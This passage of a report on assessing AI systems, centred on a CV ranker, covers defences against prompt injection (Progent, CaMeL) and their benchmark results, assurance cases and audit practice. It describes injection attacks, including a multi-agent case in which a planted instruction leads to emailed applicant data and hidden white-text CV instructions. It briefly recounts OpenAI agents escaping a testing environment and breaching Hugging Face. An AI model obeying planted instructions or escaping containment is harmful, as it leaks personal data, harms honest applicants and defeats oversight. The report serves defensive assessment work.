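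On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task performance stayed close to that of the undefended agent on both. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user, so these results show how well the language model wrote the rules and do not depend on the proven guarantee. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the updates needed approval. An assessor has to find out whether the company approves these requests automatically or has a person review them.

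### Adaptive tests of these designs

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent cut the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. The researchers also handwrote an adaptive attack on the language model that updates Progent's rules. This attack presented the malicious action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised, and it succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

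The researchers do not call the result proof, because this attack may have been weak. They did not try an automatically optimised attack or one that uses only permitted actions. They also disclose that their company builds security tools of this kind. With the protection, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

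Ma and colleagues ran a broader test on five models, using their attack that improves over six rounds. The table gives the success rate of the fixed or adaptive attack, whichever was higher, and the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Model | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, Progent | Attacks, CaMeL | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, Progent | Tasks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% |
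| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 57.9% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% |

Both designs resisted the attacks well, but CaMeL lowered task performance by between 25 and 51 percentage points. Progent reduced performance only slightly on the first benchmark, but on a second, more open-ended one, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks without a defence and 6.7% with Progent. An attacker who knew which defence was in place might succeed more often.

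CaMeL seems to reduce task success less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a set of professional tasks in which several agents work together. Task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

The same researchers found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents pass work to each other. They asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send Julie a summary of the job applicants. They also planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent pasted the summary, including the instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the data to the outsider.

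In the researchers' wider tests, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when every agent used it. None succeeded once the researchers made the agents pass untrusted data through a separate channel. If a company reports that every component uses CaMeL, the assessor should therefore trace how text moves between the components.

These designs also depend on each tool doing one specific thing. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that act only through shell commands. Across 19 models, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded, as judged by a language model. A rule that lets such an agent run commands permits almost anything unless it also checks each command.

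### Attacks that use only permitted actions

An attacker can succeed using only actions the system permits. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built 90 such cases at Amazon. In one, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites a false policy to justify $1,074.99. The agent should pay a refund, so a rule that allows refunds does not stop it from paying too much.

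Across five models, these attacks succeeded in an average of 17.0% of runs without a defence and 15.4% with Progent. In two of the models examined more closely, Progent blocked only eight of the 116 harmful calls the agents attempted. CaMeL cut the success rate to 1.3%, but even when there was no attack, its agents completed just 13.3% of tasks, compared with 95.3% for undefended agents. Some attacks probably failed only because the agent never got far enough to make the harmful decision.

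Ranking CVs has the same weakness. The ranker must read each CV and score it, so a high score is always a permitted result. Rules can prevent the scoring component from sending messages, opening other applicants' files or changing their scores. These rules would stop a malicious CV from leaking personal data or lowering its rivals' scores, but they provide no way to check whether a score of 92 is deserved.

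CaMeL would not solve this either. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that untrusted data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program shortlists the ten highest scores, an applicant who inflates their own score reaches the shortlist without breaking any rule.

Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that make an agent favour one valid option over another. They removed two from AgentDojo that use planted text to steer the agent towards a different hotel. They argue that someone who controls the information could falsify it instead, and that even a person could not tell the difference. This argument is fair for a job applicant who invents a degree, but weaker for one who hides an instruction in white text, because a recruiter reading the page would not see it.

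The company could reduce the problem by having a quarantined model copy facts from the CV into fixed fields, such as years of experience and qualifications, and having ordinary code calculate the score from them. The code could also reject any entry that does not appear in the visible text. There would then be no field for an instruction to score the CV highly. Applicants could still lie about their experience, and the ranker would no longer use the rest of the text, so the company would have to test its accuracy again.

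### Checks for the assessor

The same four questions apply to a proof and to a rule.

| Question | Certificate for the letter recogniser | Rules around the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly does it guarantee? | The answer stays the same for changes within the radius | The scoring component cannot carry out listed actions |
| What does it assume? | The stated noise level, measure of distance and confidence level | Correct rules, correct labels for untrusted data and careful approval |
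| Does the product match? | Same weights, same numerical precision, noise and voting switched on | Every action passes through the check |
| What does it leave uncovered? | Larger changes, wrong but stable answers, the meaning of the text | Biased scores, misleading summaries, harmful use of permitted actions |

To check a certificate, the assessor can rerun the calculation on the deployed build for a sample of pictures and compare the radii with those in the certificate. If the company has compressed the model since the original proof, it needs a new proof, because compression changes the weights.

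Narisetty and colleagues apply three classic requirements to code that enforces rules, which are that it must check every action, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. The assessor can test much of this without writing any injections, by replacing the language model in an isolated copy of the ranker with a short script that attempts every forbidden action by every available route. Rules that work independently of the model should block all of these attempts, and a single successful attempt disproves the guarantee. The script should also try functions built into the agent, because Shi and colleagues warn that Progent cannot protect those when it runs as a separate proxy.

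The assessor needs to check the data labels separately. If the company labels everything from the job portal as trusted, the system gives an applicant's text the same authority as a recruiter's request. The assessor should also find out how the system treats unlabeled data, since Narisetty and colleagues report that a related design, FIDES, trusts it by default. They also note that CaMeL's developers leaked information from their own system indirectly, for example by making the program fail in a way that depended on a secret.

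If the script finds no way through and the labels are correct, the assessor can record that a CV cannot make version 4.1 send a message or change another applicant's score by any route the script covered. The company's 2% limit concerns the applicant's own score, so it still has to be tested with attack campaigns.

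## Reaching a verdict and keeping it valid

After the attack campaigns, the CV ranker's file contains an inventory, scan reports, logs, a certificate, test scores and campaign results. An assessor who counts the favourable items, or averages them into a grade, misses how each one bears on the claim. Safety engineers avoid this by writing an assurance case, which *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use in a particular respect, such as safety or security.

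### Linking the evidence to the claim

An assurance case has a top claim, lower claims that together justify it, and evidence for each lower claim. The ranker's top claim is that an adaptive applicant reaches the shortlist in no more than 2% of campaigns. It follows only if all of these are true:

- The testers attacked the same build that employers use.
- The testers were at least as capable as the applicant in the claim.
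- Their results support a success rate of 2% or less.
- The vacancies and CVs in the test resemble those in the intended use.

Small doubts about the four lower claims add up. If the assessor is 90% sure of each claim and the claims are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If no two claims can fail together, it falls to 60%. An assessor who finds every part of a file "fairly convincing" may therefore have good reason to doubt the whole.

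A defeater is a specific reason why a claim could be false or the evidence might not support it. For example, the company may have updated the PDF converter two days after the test, which would defeat the claim about the build. The assessor can remove that doubt by comparing hashes. Assurance 2.0, a method for writing these cases, makes defeaters an explicit part of the argument. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the method also includes carrying confidence upwards from the evidence and checking whether the top claim is the right one.

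Some defeaters will remain. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models were not capable of scheming, meaning secretly working against their developers. DeepMind had identified important defeaters itself but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers replied that nobody can accept the remaining risk while defeaters are unmitigated. For safety-critical systems, they want the risk behind every remaining doubt to be assessed, communicated and accepted. They also suggest that reviewers decide which parts of a case are weakest before reading the developer's own view. An assessor of the ranker can do this easily, and it helps limit the influence of the company's framing on the review.

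### Why similar evidence adds little

Suppose four favourable items in the ranker's file all rest on white-text instructions, and each has a 30% chance of missing a serious weakness. If their misses were independent, all four would miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). But if there is a 20% chance that the weakness lies in visible text, which none of the four tested, they all miss it at least 20% of the time. Forty more white-text tests would not lower that minimum. One visible-text test with the same 30% miss rate would reduce it to about 6%.

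Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the same reasoning to groups of AI reviewers. If the errors of *n* reviewers have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, the group is worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, no group is ever worth more than two. They cite a measurement in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried roughly two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

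Using different tools does not completely solve the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone. The assessor usually cannot measure the correlation between items in a file, but can ask of each pair whether one oversight would explain both good results.

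*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that assessors should not pool evidence whose limits of validity differ. For example, they should not count a good score for version 4.0 as a score for version 4.1.

### The completed CV file

In the illustrative case, the attackers never reached the shortlist in 149 automated campaigns or in 30 run by people. The file now looks like this.

| Item | What it supports | How the assessor checked it | What it leaves open |
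|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and hashes | The attacked build is the one on sale | Recomputed the hashes and found all 60 sampled components in the list | How the components behave |
| Model-file scan | The file probably contains no malicious code of a known type | Planted 20 test files, of which the scanner found 18 | Triggers in the weights |
| Logs and monitoring | Staff would notice many white-text attacks | Planted 40 CVs, of which 30 raised an alert | Attacks in visible text |
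| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The company manages information security systematically | Confirmed the issuer's accreditation and the certificate's scope | Whether injected text changes a ranking |
| Fixed list of attacks | Version 4.1 ignored 490 of 500 white-text instructions | Reran the list | Applicants who adapt |
| Score history | Version 4.1 blocks more of the old attacks than earlier versions | Added 300 unpublished attacks, and the failure rate rose from 2% to 9% | How much of the progress is tuning to the test |
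| Rules around the scoring component | A CV cannot send messages or change rivals' scores | Ran a script that attempted every forbidden action | The applicant's own score |
| Attack campaigns | Automated attackers succeed in at most 2% of campaigns | Read the campaign logs, checked positions by hand and confirmed that the attackers could win with the defences off | Whether skilled people succeed more often |

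Only the campaigns directly measure the 2%. The inventory matters because it ties them to the product on sale. The score history is a reason for caution, because a filter tuned to old attacks may have weaknesses that these campaigns missed. The certificate, however good, has almost no bearing on the top claim, though it may support a separate claim about how the company maintains the ranker.

The upper bound for skilled people is still about 10%, even though pooling the two sets of campaigns would give no successes in 179 and a bound of 1.7%, comfortably within the limit. The automated campaigns provide little evidence about how often skilled people would succeed.

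The assessor should also check whether each record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a survey of public web addresses in which 74 readings stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most the instrument could read. A hash of such a reading is correct but covers only the beginning of the page. If the ranker's log keeps only the first 10,000 characters of each CV, an instruction after that point is missing from the log even though the hash chain passes every check.

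A checklist can hide the same kind of gap. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into practical checks and separates controls, such as documentation and governance, from tests of behaviour. That separation is useful because neither can replace the other. For robustness to attacks, however, the paper lists only one check, whether adversarial testing takes place, so a company could pass even if its product failed the test.

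### Choosing a decision

The assessor has five possible decisions.

| Decision | When it fits | Example for the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The lower claims hold, and someone has assessed and accepted the remaining doubts | People as well as programs complete 149 campaigns without a success |
| Accept for a narrower use | The evidence covers only part of the intended use, and the provider can enforce the limit | The ranker accepts only English-language PDFs for office jobs |
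| Demand more evidence | The provider can fill a specific gap | The company orders more campaigns by people |
| Test directly | The assessor doubts how the provider tested | The assessor's own team attacks the deployed build |
| Refuse | The evidence contradicts the claim, or nobody can close an essential gap | Attackers reach the shortlist in three of the first 15 campaigns |

The assessor should demand more evidence for this file. The claim concerns an applicant, who may well be a skilled person. Another 119 campaigns run by people would bring the number of such campaigns to 149 and cost about €71,400, at the earlier rate of €600 each.

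Narrowing the use would not help here, because a company's software can limit languages, file formats and the number of CVs per applicant but can't exclude human attackers. The company could instead raise the limit for human attackers to 10%, but it would then have to justify a rate at which 1,000 attacked vacancies might produce 100 undeserved places on shortlists, and an assessor could reasonably reject that rate.

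A notified body that refuses a certificate must give detailed reasons. If the training data is the problem, the provider must retrain the system before reapplying. AESIA explains that a provider may appeal, but cannot reapply without changing the system or the documentation that demonstrates its conformity.

The ranker's provider assesses itself, so no outside body can refuse it a certificate. The employee who judges the file needs the authority to stop a release, and the company should record who can overrule that decision and on what grounds.

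### Wording the finding

An unsound finding might read:

> Independent experts tested our CV ranker and found it secure against prompt injection.

A sound finding based on the same campaigns would be longer:

> From 9 to 27 November 2026, we tested version 4.1 of the ranker, including its converter, filter and system prompt. The attackers had the filter's code, €10,000 for preparation and up to 100 CVs per campaign. They tried to move a CV from about 80th place into the top ten, using English PDFs for office jobs with 200 applicants. Automated attackers failed in all 149 campaigns, so attackers of this kind succeed in at most 2% of campaigns, at 95% confidence. Three people failed in all 30 of their campaigns, so people with similar skills could still succeed in up to 10%. We did not test poisoned training data, stolen passwords, or other languages and file formats. This finding lapses if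 any tested component changes, if someone publishes a successful attack on a similar system, or on 31 May 2027.

With this wording, an employer who accepts Word files can see that the finding does not cover them, a later assessor can repeat the test, and a critic can argue that €10,000 is too little. They could not do these things if the finding said only "secure".

Annex V of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the EU declaration of conformity to identify the system, the provider and any standards used, and to state that the system conforms. It does not require a description of the attacks, so the finding belongs in the technical documentation, which must contain the test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. A careful employer should ask the company for the finding as well as the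 declaration.

### How much access the assessor needs

Assessors tend to ask for as much access to a model as possible, and companies resist to protect trade secrets and personal data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each auditor could inspect, how many queries it could make and how large each auditor was.

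How much access to the model's internals helped the auditor depended on the task. When the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than internal access. Internal access was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response or its response to a different input. When the task was detecting lies by large language models, the first level of internal access brought most of the benefit, and deeper access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

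Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes trade one resource for another. A company that refuses to open its model might offer more queries instead. The first two tasks used small classifiers the researchers had trained, and none of the three involved prompt injection, so the results do not show how much access a test of the ranker needs. But the second task involves a real risk for the assessor. If the company runs the tests and sends only the results, it could report the ranking of a clean CV in place of the doctored one. The assessor can remove that possibility, without inspecting the model's parameters, by running the deployed build on a computer the company does not control.

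Outside investigators' access can be very narrow even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues describe how autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation over six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Such an investigation can still produce useful findings, but readers need to know its limits before they treat the absence of a finding as reassurance.

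### Independence, payment and competence

Whoever pays an assessor can influence the result without asking for a particular verdict, because the assessor may want to be hired again. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends safeguards already standard in finance, including public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, limits on selling other services to the same client, and disclosure of financial ties. These measures would have been relevant in the Delve dispute, where customers had to ask who had written the auditors' conclusions.

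Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that independence is a matter of degree and has three parts: who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's tools share components with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. They grade each part from 0 to 3 and take the lowest as the overall grade. An outside firm hired by the ranker's provider would score 2 for control. If the firm judged the attacks with the same family of language model that the ranker uses, and relied on logs the provider could rewrite, the overall grade would be much lower.

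They give notified bodies the top grade for control, which seems too high. Grade 2 fits better, because their definition reserves the top grade for auditors that someone other than the audited company appoints and pays, and a provider normally chooses and pays its notified body.

In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an outside auditor that shares the audited system's model family catches and reports 8.9% of faults in the worst case, compared with 51.6% for an in-house team that has a different model and well-protected records. These percentages are not real detection rates, because Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs instead of measuring them and left out anything that human auditors find themselves. The practical advice is still sensible, because hiring an outsider doesn't remove a blind spot that comes from shared tools.

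Assessors need to be competent as well as independent. An accountant with no ties to the company may still be unable to judge an attack campaign. The team assessing the ranker needs to know how to attack language models, how to check the statistics and how recruiters read CVs. If the team lacks one of these skills, the finding should state which conclusions depend on it.

### The catalogue by Owotogbe and colleagues

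In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (October 2026), Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues made the most systematic attempt so far to list what a robustness audit should cover. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and drew 43 requirements from them. They then asked practitioners to rate each requirement on a five-point scale. Of the 5,504 ratings from 128 valid responses, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree".

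Many of the requirements match the steps an assessor of the ranker would take. Auditors should define the audit's claim and exclusions, state what they could not inspect, disclose who chose and funds them, and reassess the system after important changes. Two respondents pointed out that the list neglected outside models and services, so the researchers added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated, that auditors explain how limited access to such components restricts their conclusion.

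Support was weaker for some of the more demanding items. Independent review received 75.8% agreement, just above the researchers' 75% threshold for "strongly supported", and a fifth of respondents were neutral. By comparison, checking data quality received 87.5% agreement.

The survey is weak evidence that the requirements are the right ones. The researchers invited 1,720 people through GitHub and LinkedIn, and 143 (8.3%) replied. People who already favour auditing were probably more likely to answer. About 81% of the valid respondents had three years' experience or less in assessing or auditing robustness, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. Most of the statements describe good practice in terms so general that they are hard to disagree with.

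The literature search required words such as "practitioner" or "developer" together with words such as "interview" or "survey", and Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that this may have excluded technical robustness studies. Papers that break defences rarely contain interviews, so the search terms may explain why the catalogue has no separate requirement for an attacker who adapts, although it includes requirements to use adversarial examples and to state assumptions about attackers.

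Nobody has yet tried the catalogue's requirements in a real audit. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest giving several auditors the same system and comparing the evidence they request, the tests they choose and the conclusions they reach, with and without the catalogue. Until someone does this, the catalogue is useful for finding omissions in an audit plan, but following it does not show that an audit was done well. The project received funding from Deloitte, which sells auditing services. The researchers report that Deloitte had no role in the study.

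### When the verdict lapses

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume that the system is fairly stable, that the evidence is fairly stable, and that people manage changes. AI systems strain all three assumptions. The paper therefore recommends tracking "invalidation events", which are changes that undermine the argument. For the ranker, only some of these events have legal consequences.

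Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it may affect compliance, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. Replacing the ranker's language model without having planned for it would almost certainly qualify, and so would selling the ranker as a tool for deciding promotions.

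For systems that keep learning after release, the Act does not count changes as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The exception is reasonable, since nobody could run a full assessment after every weekly update. But a provider could abuse it by describing future changes so broadly that they cover almost anything. The documentation must also explain how the system will stay compliant as it changes and include test reports on the changes. An assessor should therefore expect each planned change to have limits and a test that the new version must pass before release.

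If a notified body issued the certificate, the provider must tell it about any change it plans that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. The provider must also report such changes when it "otherwise becomes aware" of them, which matters for products that depend on an outside model, because the model's developer can change it without asking the provider. Under internal control there is no body to notify, so the provider judges whether its change is substantial.

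A new attack can make a verdict obsolete even if the system has not changed. Article 43(4) does not cover this case because nothing has been modified. The system must still perform consistently throughout its lifecycle and be monitored after sale, but neither duty sets a date for the next attack test. The sample finding therefore has an expiry date and lists new attacks as a reason for it to lapse.

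| Event | New assessment under Article 43(4)? | What the ranker's assessor should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The company replaces the language model without having planned for it | Almost certainly | The inventory, scans and all attack campaigns |
| The company sells the ranker for promotion decisions | Yes, because the purpose has changed | The claim itself, then the tests that follow from it |
| An outside text-recognition service changes | Only if the change may affect compliance and the provider had not planned for it | The standard set of test documents, then attacks that use scanned CVs |
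| Somebody publishes a new injection technique | No | A short campaign with that technique, and a full one if it works |
| The company corrects a spelling mistake in the user interface | No | The hashes, to confirm that nothing else changed |

Practitioners surveyed by Owotogbe and colleagues supported reassessment, with 83.6% agreement, but one cautioned against repeating it after every minor change. The assurance case helps to limit the work because it shows which lower claims a change affects. If only the PDF converter changes, the company's security certificate is as valid as before, but the attack results no longer apply to the product on sale.

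### What carries over from medical devices

Notified bodies for medical devices already deal with software that changes after approval. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes that the vast majority of devices that contain AI need a notified body.

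The two laws will apply side by side. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, a statement from the association of medical-device notified bodies, explains that one integrated assessment will cover both. Baker McKenzie's *Medical device AI in limbo* (2026) argues that device law already had the infrastructure to address many AI-specific concerns, with some targeted guidance, but concedes that the AI Act is more explicit about bias and the quality of training data. The value of that infrastructure for assessing resistance to attacks depends on whether the notified bodies' reviewers can judge an adversarial test, and experience with encrypted connections and software updates does not guarantee that they can.

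The surveillance of approved devices is a better model. AESIA describes annual audits, unannounced visits and a fresh review every five years. The audits can lead a notified body to suspend, limit or withdraw a certificate. Significant changes to a device's design or purpose require a new assessment. Annex VII of the AI Act requires "periodic audits" but gives no interval and does not mention unannounced visits.

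Unannounced checks would also work well for the CV ranker. An auditor who arrives without warning can submit planted CVs before anyone can clear a backlog of alerts. A fixed renewal date is also worth copying, because it means someone has to reassess the ranker even when the company considers every change minor. The ranker's provider could adopt both voluntarily by hiring an outside auditor.

The intervals would need to be much shorter than five years, because the success rate of prompt injection attacks against the same model can change within months as testers improve their methods. Full reassessment is also slow. AESIA reports that approval of a medical device in Spain took six to 12 months on average and now takes up to 18. If an assessment took 18 months and the company released a new ranker every month, 17 more versions could appear before the body finished assessing the first. A workable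 arrangement would combine a thorough initial assessment with short attack tests at every release, and have the notified body or an outside auditor check a sample of those tests.

Device assessors also weigh risks against benefits, but their method is hard to apply to the CV ranker. A patient who accepts the risk of an insulin pump also receives the benefit. With the CV ranker, the employer saves time, while a successful attack harms an honest applicant, who loses an interview and never learns why. An assessor who copies the medical method should therefore not let the employer's time saved offset the applicant's loss.
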